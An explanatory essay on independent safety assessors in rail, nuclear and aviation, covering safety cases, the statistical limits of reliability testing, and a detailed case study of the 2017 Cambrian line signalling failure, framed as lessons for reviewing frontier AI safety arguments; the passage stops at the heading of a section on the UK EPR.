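# Independent safety assessors in rail, nuclear and aviation, and what frontier AI can take from them

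## What a safety assessor judges when nothing has failed

An independent safety assessor is a person or organisation, outside the team that designed a system, that judges whether the argument for the system's safety holds. Railways, nuclear power and aviation all rely on such assessors, under different names. Assessors usually do most of this work before the system has carried a passenger or run at full power, so there is no accident record to consult. They have only the designer's reasoning and the tests, calculations and records the designer offers to support it.

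Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to write similar safety arguments, and a few outside reviewers have begun to examine them. The rail, nuclear and aviation industries have been doing this for decades. AI developers and their reviewers might copy some of these industries' working habits, but they would first want to understand why some reviews failed badly.

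### A level crossing as an example

The designer's reasoning is usually called a safety case. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, describes one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. Other industries use the term in much the same way, for an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

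At an imaginary level crossing, where a road runs across a railway, a sensor on the track detects an approaching train, and a controller then switches on the warning lights and lowers the barriers. The designer claims that the barriers are fully down before any train reaches the road. The argument is that the barriers come down in 25 seconds, while the fastest train on the line, travelling at 160 kilometres an hour, takes about 40 seconds to cover the 1,800 metres from the sensor to the road. That leaves 15 seconds to spare. The evidence is a survey of the distance, the speed limits for the line, a log of timed barrier movements and the test records for the sensor.

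The claim is what the designer asserts, the evidence is what the designer relies on, and the argument is why the evidence supports the claim. Most of the problems are in the argument, even though on a crossing this simple it may look too obvious to write down. The timing log may come from a mild week in May, and the barriers are slower in frost. A light train on rusty rails may not trip the sensor. Five years on, the railway may raise the speed limit to 200 kilometres an hour, which would cut the warning to 32 seconds and the margin to 7. Assurance specialists call a reason for doubt of this sort a defeater. The designer has also claimed nothing so far about a lorry stuck between the barriers, so the crossing could be dangerous even if every item of evidence in the file were perfect.

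### Who does what, and who answers for it

Four parties are involved in such a case. The designer builds the crossing and writes the safety case, or pays somebody to write it. A verifier, often from the same company, checks each piece of work against its specification, for example whether the barriers come down when the sensor trips, as the drawings require. The assessor judges more broadly whether the specification was right and whether the whole argument supports the claim. The authority, normally a government regulator, decides whether the crossing may open. In practice the roles can overlap. ONR's inspectors, for instance, assess safety cases themselves and also advise on whether to grant permission.

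*Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, written by Jovicic for the European Union Agency for Railways, distinguishes the assessor's role from the company's. The company that proposes a change to the railway carries out the risk assessment and is solely responsible for showing that every risk is under control. The assessment body checks how the company did this, judges whether the results are suitable and delivers a report. Rail law requires the body to be independent of the system's design and operation. It also offers no advice or solutions, since an assessor who told the designer to move a sensor back 300 metres would then be assessing their own idea.

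The assessor's output is therefore mostly a list of findings, which are concerns the designer has to answer. A finding is closed when the assessor accepts the answer. The assessor works within a remit, which is whatever they have been asked and authorised to examine, so an assessor with a remit for the controller may never look at the road.

Legal responsibility never moves to the assessor. ONR places it on the "dutyholder", usually the company that holds the nuclear site licence, even when contractors write the safety case. The dutyholder must have enough technical ability to understand what the contractors wrote and act on it. Responsibility stays with the dutyholder because a company that could hand over its liability would have less reason to read the safety case.

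### Why testing cannot settle the question

It is natural to ask why anyone bothers with arguments. The designer could run the barriers many times and count the failures.

Suppose the designer claims that the barriers fail to come down for at most one in 10,000 approaching trains. Engineers call this figure the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, which is the chance that a protective system does not act when it has to. Each approaching train is one demand. If the barriers fail with probability p on each demand, the chance that they work n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A run without failures is convincing evidence only if bad barriers would be unlikely to produce one. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a run falls to 1% when 0.9999ⁿ = 0.01, which gives an n of about 46,000 trains.

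Running that many tests takes about a month on a test rig that simulates one train a minute. On the real line, with fifty trains a day, it takes two and a half years, and the public is driving over the crossing the whole time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tests for the same target, which appeared in the assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

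Statisticians describe the result as 99% confidence, meaning that barriers which missed the target would have had at most a 1 in 100 chance of passing the tests. This is different from a 99% chance that the barriers meet the target.

Targets of this size are at the top of a scale used in many industries, the safety integrity level (SIL), which grades how dependable a safety function must be from 1 to 4. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, a SIL 4 function that acts on demand must have a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states elsewhere that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

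The difficulty is much greater for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from the figure that aviation authorities use for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of service, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Supporting the figure at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or some 525,000 years, by the same reasoning that gave 46,000 tests for the crossing.

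Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center in 1993, considers a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If a system just meets that requirement, a tester should expect to wait over a million years for a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten.

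Running the tests faster than real time helps when demands are rare. If a system receives one input a day, and a rig can check each input in a tenth of a second, a million years of operation can be tested in a little over a year. A flight control computer takes ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip. Reactor shutdown systems and level crossings are therefore easier to test this way than software that acts continuously.

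Frequent faults turn up early and rare ones remain, which makes it hard to demonstrate a very low failure rate by fixing faults and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs, using a model that fitted the early faults well. For one program, the projection reached the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take around 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

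### What the calculation assumes

Even the modest figure of 46,000 tests rests on three assumptions, and an assessor has to ask about each of them.

The ordinary calculation assumes, among other things, that tests are independent, so that for a system with a given probability of failure on demand (pfd), passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when an assessor mostly believes this but keeps a little doubt, for example a 5% chance that successes come in clusters. They calculated the lowest confidence compatible with those beliefs. It first rises with each failure-free test, much as in the ordinary calculation, then peaks and declines towards zero. The decline makes sense because, after an enormous run without failure, the assessor should wonder whether the tests are all easy, or whether the program that marks the results is missing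 failures. In the extreme case, where a system that passes once will always pass, a system with a pfd slightly worse than 1 in 10,000 has about a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. The decline is a worst case, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that it matters much less if the assessor has some reason to think the software contains no faults at all.

The calculation also assumes realistic demands. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that the chance of generating a given test must equal the chance of meeting that situation in service. For the crossing, the tests must include slow freight trains, frosty mornings and power cuts in the same proportions as in service, and somebody has to know those proportions. Evidence from another setting counts for less. In a worked example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational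 Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in an old setting count as only about 120 in a new one, even though the new setting is gentler.

Finally, the system must stay the same. If the barriers fail on test 30,000 and the designer repairs the controller, the earlier tests were of a different controller. Most models of software improvement assume that repairs succeed, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make things. They see no way to gain high confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time again.

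### Starting from some belief

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics is the natural tool for combining that knowledge with test results. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests, then revises those probabilities using the results. Littlewood and Strigini worked through this approach and found the results discouraging. An observer with no prior belief who has watched a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. For even odds of lasting 10⁹ hours, the observer therefore needs to see 10⁹ hours without failure. Prior belief can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. In one of their examples, a tester who has 1,000 hours available and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially believe in the million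 hours before testing begins.

Later researchers, many of them also at City University in London, have concentrated on keeping unjustified assumptions out of the prior belief. Their method is called conservative Bayesian inference, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains it clearly. A full set of prior probabilities contains far more detail than any assessor can justify, and when tests have produced few or no failures, the unjustified detail can determine the result. The assessor therefore states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000". The method then searches all the sets of prior probabilities that agree with this statement and uses the least favourable one.

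For a run of n tests without failure, a prior confidence θ that the pfd is no more than ε, and a looser target p, their result reduces to

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This is the lowest probability that the system meets the target. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 100,000 and the target is 1 in 10,000, that probability reaches 99% after about 26,600 failure-free tests. The comparison with 46,000 tests is loose, because this 99% really is a degree of belief about the system, but it shows roughly how much testing is saved, and that saving is useful on a test rig. For a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours, with the same 90% confidence in a rate ten times better, the formula still requires around 2.7 billion failure-free hours. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

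More recent papers extend the method and add warnings. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the starting belief that is most pessimistic about the pfd may not be the most pessimistic about the next thousand demands, so an assessor cannot use the same one for every claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for releasing self-driving vehicles in stages. Each stage is small enough to contain the risk, and its safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next. This is a sensible way to manage the problem, but part of the evidence comes from exposing the public to risk.

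In every version, somebody has to decide whether the designer has earned the 90%. No amount of calculation removes that step.

### What is left for judgement

Littlewood and Strigini saw two ways to proceed when testing cannot demonstrate the required reliability. Regulators can stop trying to demonstrate it and accept the system on other grounds, or engineers can design the system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. The guidance for airliner software took the first approach. It set no numerical requirement, on the stated ground that methods for estimating software error did not earn enough confidence. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow anyone to assume a probability of failure on demand better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. At Sizewell B, according to Salako and Zhao, the software-based protection system had a target of 1 in 1,000,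 and a second system, built from hardwired circuits, had a target of 1 in 10,000. If both meet their targets and fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1 in 10 million.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems is valid only if they fail independently, and whether they do is one of the main things an assessor examines. A common cause failure is a single fault that defeats two or more safeguards the designer counted as separate. If the crossing has two independent sensors, each with a pfd of 1 in 100, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if one in ten of each sensor's failures comes from a shared power supply, both fail together about once in 1,000 demands. An assessor could not detect this from either sensor's test record alone.

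Separate power supplies deal with that case, but shared design mistakes are harder to deal with. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, written by separate teams, with a voter that takes the majority answer. If each version errs once in a million executions and the versions err independently, a system that executes once a second has a failure probability of roughly 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere up to about 10⁻². John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and gave them a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report one explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level that matters. If a coincident failure occurs once in ten million hours,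 a century of testing would probably not produce one, and the testers would conclude that nothing was wrong.

The assessor must also judge whether the list of hazards is complete, because tests sample only the situations that somebody thought of. ONR asks for systematic fault analysis across all modes of operation, including the connections to power supplies, neighbouring plants and emergency services. This is sound advice, but it cannot guarantee a complete list. An assessor can check that the designer used a recognised method and consulted people who know the work, and can try to think of missing hazards. Finding none does not show that the list is complete, since the assessor and the designer may have had similar training and overlooked the same hazards.

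The assessor also judges the design's assumptions. The crossing depends on a top speed of 160 kilometres an hour, and a careful designer states this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini describe the useful discipline of estimating the chance that an assumption is false and supposing that the system fails whenever it is. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the speed limit in the file is wrong, then on this cautious reckoning no number of barrier tests can support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Mathematical proof has the same weakness, because it applies to a description of the controller and its surroundings, and that description may not match what the builders installed.

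Assessors often rely on the quality of the development process because they can see whether competent people followed a good method and kept records. This is real evidence, but rather weak. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no view about a method and then sees it succeed in n out of n projects. The observer should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Even that figure assumes the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that similarity for software. British nuclear inspectors therefore want a separate examination of the finished software as well as evidence about how it was developed.

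The assessor's verdict is a judgement about an argument, but it isn't arbitrary. An assessor can show that two safeguards share a power supply, or that nobody timed the barriers in frost, and the designer then has to address the problem. ONR expects the designer to help by stating where the case is uncertain, optimistic or weak. Even so, the verdict can be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

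### How far the known cases can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about assessors comes from cases where something went wrong. Official investigations followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the flooding of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a signalling failure on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Investigators could demand internal papers, interview the people who signed off the work, and publish what they found. But when an assessor spots a shared power supply at the drawing stage, the designer moves a cable and the closed finding goes into a file that hardly anyone opens. Some regulators publish their assessments as they go along, but most do not.

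Failed reviews are therefore far better documented than successful ones, and nobody can work out from the cases how often assessors err, because the cases don't show how many reviews were done. Four failures in forty reviews would be a very different record from four in forty thousand. Hindsight also distorts the inquiries, because an investigator who knows which warning mattered can find it in the file much more easily than an assessor who had several hundred others to read. The inquiries are still good evidence of how a review can fail, and a handful of well-documented cases is enough for that purpose.

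## The rail assessor and the Cambrian line signalling failure

European rail has two kinds of independent assessor. Engineering standards for signalling provide for an independent safety assessor (ISA), which can be a person or a firm. European Union law provides for an assessment body, which does a similar job but must meet stricter entry requirements. The Cambrian line in Wales had an ISA when its new signalling came into full use in 2011. The ISA asked a good question about one subsystem but accepted a poor answer, and that subsystem failed in 2017.

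### Three kinds of safety case

The main signalling standard is EN 50129, published by CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body. *EN 50129:2018* (2018) applies both to generic systems and to systems for one particular application. The distinction matters because manufacturers sell the same equipment to many railways and want to avoid arguing for its safety from scratch each time.

The standard therefore provides for three kinds of safety case. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's official report on the Cambrian failure, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), describes them. A generic product safety case is meant to prove that a reusable product meets a stated safety target. A generic application safety case does the same for a collection of products in a particular type of use. A specific application safety case covers a single installation,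 with one part for the design and another for the physical work.

For the level crossing in the previous section, the barrier controller would have a generic product case. The controller, sensor and barriers together would have a generic application case, perhaps for rural crossings on lines where trains run at up to 160 kilometres an hour. The survey of the 1,800 metres of track would belong in the specific case for that one crossing.

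Each case relies on the one before it, so guidance on a companion standard, EN 50126, calls for the product case to define the conditions under which the product meets its target, and its connections to other equipment. Without a product case, the engineers who build the product into a larger system have no list of conditions to check. European law does not fill this gap. *CSM-RA and EN 50126*, a comparison of the two sets of rules by the consultancy Risktec, points out that the EU regulation has no guidance on arguing for safety at the level of a generic product or application.

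### Independence and the ban on solutions

How independent an assessor must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). Spalding's *Independent Safety Assessment in the Railway Industry* reproduces a scale from the Yellow Book, a British guide to railway safety management, which adapted it from the general standard IEC 61508. At SIL 1, a person outside the work is enough. The guide recommends an independent person or department at SIL 2 and an independent department or organisation at SIL 3. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from a separate organisation. The scale makes sense because an honest, careful colleague may still have the same manager and deadline as the people being assessed.

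The ban on offering solutions applies to ISAs as well as to assessment bodies. Spalding tells ISAs "do not suggest solutions", so that the project owns every design decision. Jovicic gives a more detailed rule for assessment bodies. An assessor may give advice that would suit any similar project, such as how to interpret a standard or what usually follows from choosing a certain technology, but may not advise on which design option to take or how to deal with a specific hazard.

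Under this rule, an assessor who receives a weak answer to a finding can't fix the answer themselves. They can only accept it, ask again or leave the finding open, and the last two options delay the project.

Spalding encourages assessors to look for what is missing and not to confine themselves to documents and checklists. That takes experience, and for a long time few people checked whether assessors had it. Cheeseman (2017) wrote in *Independent Assessment Accreditation* that, as far as he could tell, no one assessed the independent assessors. He was promoting a new accreditation scheme, so he had a reason to find a gap. Spalding describes an earlier scheme in which Network Rail, the owner of the Cambrian infrastructure, audited assessor firms and kept a list of those it had approved.

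### The assessment body in European law

Regulation 402/2013 applies to any significant change to the railway, including changes to signalling and to how a company operates or organises itself. The company making the change, which the Regulation calls the proposer, decides whether the change is significant. If so, the proposer appoints an assessment body, which has no say in the decision about significance.

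An assessment body must hold accreditation or an equivalent form of state recognition. Jovicic contrasts this with the signalling standards, which describe the competence and independence an ISA should have but do not require it to demonstrate either. EU rail law does not recognise the ISA, so an ISA cannot take the assessment body's place. In practice, the assessment body almost always acts as ISA too, according to *Safety Management* from Ricardo, the group that now includes the Cambrian assessor.

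The Regulation relies on ISO/IEC 17020 for independence, a general standard that sorts inspection bodies into types A, B and C. A type A body is fully separate from the companies whose work it inspects. Type B and type C bodies can be part of such a company, but type B bodies work only for their own company, while type C bodies may also work for others. The Regulation allows all three types, but every body must show that it had no part in designing, supplying, installing, operating or maintaining the system under review, or in assessing the system's risks.

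Jovicic defends allowing in-house assessors by arguing that some fields of railway engineering have very few experts, and the only competent ones may work for the company. In such a case he would accept less independence to get more competence. This is a fair argument for a rare speciality, although an in-house expert is also more likely to share the company's assumptions.

The proposer can disagree with the assessment body's conclusions as long as it justifies and documents the disagreement. When the national safety authority decides whether to authorise the system, however, it can demand further checks only if it demonstrates a substantial safety risk. Other countries must also accept the assessment without repeating it, provided they use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and apply equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. Any new assessment then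 concentrates on what is different. These limits avoid much duplicated effort, but they also make shallow work by the first assessor harder to correct.

### Substance or process

By 2018, people in the industry disagreed about how deep the assessment should go. Jovicic put the question to the EU's assessment bodies, which agree on common practice through the ASBO Cooperation. The group accepted an answer in June 2019.

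ASBO Cooperation's *Working method of the Assessment Body* records the disagreement. Some companies and assessment bodies thought the assessment body's job was to confirm that the proposer had followed each step of the risk management process, and expected an ISA to do any deeper technical work. Others thought the assessment body had to judge whether the results were good enough for the system to be safe. At the level crossing, an assessor of the first sort would confirm that the company held a hazard workshop and kept a log. An assessor of the second sort would read the log, notice that it doesn't mention frost, and ask why.

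The group chose the second view. An assessment body has to identify the highest risks by its own judgement, regardless of the proposer's ranking. It then traces each one from the hazard to the evidence that the safeguard works, a check that assessors call a vertical slice. It can sample the rest. The group advises against telling the proposer in detail which areas the assessor will examine, because the proposer might then concentrate its effort there. The assessor logs each problem and tracks it until the proposer resolves it satisfactorily, or reports it as open at the end.

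The European Union Agency for Railways' *Annex 10* (2022), a guide to the EU's signalling rules, mentions long discussions about whether those rules limit the independent assessment to the safety requirements they contain. An assessor who reads the rules that way might leave out equipment that they don't cover, such as the equipment that failed on the Cambrian line.

### What happened on the Cambrian line

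The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the Welsh coast. They were the British pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces trackside signals with radio messages. A computer at the Machynlleth control centre, called the radio block centre, sends each train permission to proceed and its speed limits. A screen in the cab shows the driver the current limit, and the system supervises the train's speed automatically.

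Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions on a separate subsystem called GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven, all on the coast line to Pwllheli. They slowed trains near level crossings where people would otherwise have had too little time to see a train coming.

The radio block centre kept its permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart. It kept temporary restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart wipes, so GEST had to resend them each time. The signallers then compared the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list. If the two matched, they clicked an icon and trains could move.

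Just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested a section of track that the radio block centre had already allocated to another train. The centre restarted itself as a precaution, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. This time the restrictions for the coast line did not reload, but the GEST screen showed all of them in place, and at about 23:19 the signallers allowed normal running to resume.

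Three trains ran on the affected line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported a problem. The fourth, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, went through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with his display. There was no accident, but at that speed anyone on the crossing who saw the train coming would have had less than half the intended time to get clear.

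At ten or more restarts a year, the line had probably been through more than sixty since 2011. Even if they had all gone well until then, sixty successes give 99% confidence only that no more than about 1 restart in 14 goes wrong, by the calculation in the previous section, so years of service had shown very little about this safeguard.

### One thread behind both the upload and the check

The GEST server ran several small programs, called threads, side by side. One exchanged data with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. The Operation thread sat between them and passed the signallers' restrictions towards the radio block centre. It also compared the restrictions the radio block centre reported holding with those the signallers had entered, and passed the result to the screen.

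By the time of the restart, the Operation thread had very probably stopped. It had no alarm, and the alarms on the two outer threads' connections did not sound because those threads were still running and exchanging messages every half second. The radio block centre restarted with an empty memory and, with the Operation thread stopped, received no restrictions. The terminal received new data only when something changed, and no change reached it, so it kept displaying the flags from before the restart in the green that meant a confirmed restriction. The icon that allowed trains to run also became active, although any mismatch should have kept it locked.

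A corrupted database entry probably caused the stoppage. GEST stored each restriction in two formats and matched them by an identity code. In laboratory tests, the Operation thread stopped if the codes disagreed when a standby server took over and read its database. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch could not confirm that this had happened in Wales, because the staff who restored the service deleted the database and overwrote the event logs. It did find that stopping the thread was the only failure that reproduced what the staff had seen.

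The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), had foreseen part of the danger. The radio block centre had to meet SIL 4, but Ansaldo STS had designed GEST only to SIL 2, so it added the signallers' visual check to make up the difference. The check could work only if the screen was accurate when the upload failed. But the upload and the screen both depended on the Operation thread, so a single stoppage lost the restrictions and hid the loss, which made it a common cause failure. The two signallers had followed their procedure, and the stale screen matched their printed list.

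The failure produced a few visible signs. In a normal restart the flags turn red, disappear and come back one at a time. When the thread had stopped, they all came back at once, already green. The laboratory system also produced a brief "unknown exception" message, which at Machynlleth would have appeared on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The signallers' duties did not include watching the flags return, and neither their training nor the manual explained the message.

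### The missing requirement

The mistake began in the specifications. Ansaldo STS engineers in France turned the system requirements into software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the software from those. One requirement was that the screen should always show the actual status of the restrictions. Software with a single intermediate thread could do this in normal operation. Neither specification stated that data for the screen had to take a different path from data for the upload. The investigators think the Spanish team probably did not know this was needed.

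The hazard log included a safety requirement that the data on the screen must always agree with the data from the radio block centre. Ansaldo STS assigned this requirement to validation test 27, but nothing in the test would show that it was met. The company could not produce any documented analysis of how a thread failure would affect the requirement.

A vertical slice of the kind the ASBO Cooperation now expects would have had a good chance of exposing this. The loss of speed restrictions was an obvious high-risk topic, and an assessor who traced the requirement from the hazard log to test 27 would have found very little evidence that it had been met. But the group wrote its guidance eight years after the Cambrian signalling opened, and the assessor there was an ISA working under the older standards.

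Even Hitachi, the company that made GEST, had to reverse engineer the software for the investigation because so little of the original design work survived. In a statement that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch published with its report, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, compared the parts of a digital system to black boxes. He warned that their possible failures are especially hard to understand when a railway buys them off the shelf or takes them from another application.

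### How the assessor closed the finding

Ansaldo STS had adapted GEST from software for the high-speed line between Madrid and Lerida, for use on both the Cambrian line and the LGVEE, the high-speed line from near Paris towards Strasbourg. The Cambrian safety argument relied on work for the French line, plus an analysis of what would be different in Wales.

Two organisations had to examine that argument. Lloyd's Register Rail, now part of Ricardo, was the ISA. Under the rules of Network Rail, the client, the ISA had to review the safety documents before they reached Network Rail's System Review Panel. The panel considered the issues the ISA had identified and then decided whether to accept the safety case.

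There was no generic product safety case for GEST. Ansaldo STS covered it in a generic application case for the whole control centre. That case included a GEST safety report, which referred to the analysis of differences from the French version. In the safety report, Ansaldo STS wrote that the French product "meets safety requirements and achieves the required SIL 2 integrity level", but did not mention that the French design was unfinished and might change. Network Rail countersigned the report.

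Lloyd's Register Rail raised a category 1 observation, its most serious grade, because it had not seen an ISA report showing a full independent assessment of the correct baseline version of the French GEST. It asked Ansaldo STS for a copy. It was right to ask, because the Welsh argument started from the claim that the French product was safe, and the assessor wanted to know who had checked that claim and on which version.

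Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no product safety case because the French client, the national railway SNCF, had not required one. (Hitachi later told investigators that such a case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software.) Instead of the ISA report, Ansaldo STS supplied a record of SNCF's comments on a safety document. The comments included five issues relevant to GEST, all of which the French project had closed.

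According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's reconstruction, Lloyd's Register Rail had three choices at this point: ask Ansaldo STS for more justification, report the matter to Network Rail's panel, or close the observation. It closed the observation, reasoning that SNCF's review showed the baseline had been independently assessed, with no significant issues outstanding.

The substitute fell short of the request in several ways. The assessor had asked for an ISA's report, but SNCF was the customer. SNCF had commented on a document about the entire French signalling system, of which GEST was one part, and had done so before that system went into service, while the design could still change. The five closed issues show that SNCF found five things to ask about, but not how thoroughly it looked or whether it considered what happens to temporary restrictions after a restart.

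The investigators concluded that GEST's safety documents were not an adequate substitute for a product safety case, because Ansaldo STS had not identified in them how dependable GEST's storage and automatic reloading of restrictions had to be. They believed a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the weakness. They added, more cautiously, that if the assessor had pressed for more or left the observation open, the panel would have had a clearer view of the departure from the normal process and might have asked for further assurance.

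### The French change that never reached Wales

After SNCF's review and before the new French signalling system went into service, Ansaldo STS changed the system's radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, so a restart could no longer erase them as it had in Wales.

Ansaldo STS made the change to avoid an awkward arrangement on the French line, where track maintenance staff set the restrictions from a terminal away from the signallers. With volatile memory, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to check the restrictions and unlock the system after every restart. The change also removed the fault's dangerous effect, apparently without Ansaldo STS knowing the fault existed.

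So the Cambrian line kept a design that the French project it came from had abandoned, and neither the ISA nor Network Rail knew about the change. Under Jovicic's conditions for reusing an approval, a difference in who operates a system and from where would count as a difference in operational conditions and would need its own assessment. The Cambrian project did analyse differences between the two lines, but it compared the Cambrian line with a French design that later changed.

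A message to Wales about the French change to non-volatile memory might not have been enough. Engineers could have fitted this memory on the Cambrian line even after the new signalling was in use, but Ansaldo STS told investigators that it had not considered this necessary, because the signallers' visual check already served the same purpose. Anyone who trusted that check would have seen the French change as a convenience. Somebody had to ask whether the check was independent of the upload to see that the change mattered for safety.

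### Who else could have caught it

Other organisations also had a chance to catch the fault, and the ISA's remit made it harder for the ISA to do so. Network Rail had asked it to assess safety justification documents in the early stages of the project. According to the remit documents, neither the ISA nor Network Rail's various review groups were responsible for critically assessing the GEST system requirements or software requirements, the two documents that lacked the crucial requirement.

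The Rail Accident Investigation Branch is harder on the ISA in the summary of its report, which states that Network Rail and the ISA were both required to review the design documentation and did not identify its lack of clear definition. The detailed account of the remit is the better guide to what the ISA had to do. Under that remit, the ISA can be excused for not examining the specifications in detail, but not for closing its own finding, because it had already asked about the French baseline, and that question was within its remit.

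Network Rail had the wider duty, because the European standards expect the client to help develop the system requirements and the safety requirements for a new product. It reviewed and accepted the GEST safety case, including both specifications, but did not notice the missing requirement for separate data paths, the non-standard process or the reliance on a French design that was liable to change. Network Rail had little experience of the technology. It had hired contractors and formed expert groups to make up for this, but the investigators think it probably still lacked the expertise to review the GEST requirements rigorously. A client without that expertise is likely to rely on its assessor, but Network Rail had left the relevant documents out of the assessor's remit.

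Another reviewer, the notified body, checked the signalling against the EU's technical specifications, whose main purpose is to let trains from different countries run on the same lines. The specifications covered the radio block centre and the radio link to trains but not GEST, which was peripheral equipment, so the notified body did not have to examine in detail how GEST worked. Yet the radio block centre, which had a SIL 4 target, depended on GEST for its temporary speed restrictions after every restart.

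All three reviewers could therefore give an understandable reason for not having looked inside GEST. The ISA could cite SNCF's review, the panel could cite the lack of an open ISA finding on the subject, and the notified body could cite the limits of its scope. The investigators did not try to establish exactly how Ansaldo STS overlooked the fault, because they expected to learn little from it given how much the companies' working methods had changed since then.

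### Recommendations and repairs

Shortly after the incident, the control centre began entering every restriction by hand after a restart and running a test train before normal service. It later switched to deliberately restarting the system a second time and checking it independently on a separate data logger, which gave staff a separate view of the system that the GEST screen had not provided. Maintenance staff also began checking daily that trains were receiving the restrictions.

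The Rail Accident Investigation Branch made five recommendations. The first was for Network Rail to develop a mandatory procedure for its role as a client for safety-critical software, including rules for reusing a system that another project has accepted. The branch also asked Hitachi to review its safety processes, and Network Rail to improve how the industry learns from software failures. The fourth recommendation was a procedure for preserving data after a failure on the Cambrian lines, and the fifth was a technical solution, built to SIL 4, to restore the correct restrictions after a restart.

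Two further lessons were for assessors. When a safety argument relies on an earlier project that did not follow the standard process, they should take extra care and make sure the earlier use was comparable. Before accepting another reviewer's conclusions, they should understand what that reviewer examined and how thoroughly. Ricardo reported that it had revised its methods while working towards accreditation. Its assessors now check more systematically that the designer has recorded the assumptions behind a system's safe behaviour, and they look for evidence that each safety requirement has been implemented.

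Progress on the recommendations took years. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator to the investigators, reported that the third and fifth were closed. In response to the third, the industry had built a free library of case studies on software failures, mostly from outside rail. The first had led to a new rail industry standard, RIS-0745, broadly a guide to applying the European standards.

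For the fifth, Hitachi gave the Cambrian radio block centre non-volatile memory for temporary restrictions, much as Ansaldo STS had done in France before the signalling there went into service. Network Rail has used it since May 2022, and tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur. The argument for the new software relies on compliance with the European development standards. Stewart adds that Network Rail's own tests formed no significant part of that argument, because conventional testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. A separate body, NCB, assessed the compliance before Network Rail's panel carried out a final review. The 2011 system also went through an assessor and a panel, but the new design depends less on them because the radio block centre now keeps the restrictions in memory through a restart.

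## The British nuclear regulator and the UK EPR control system

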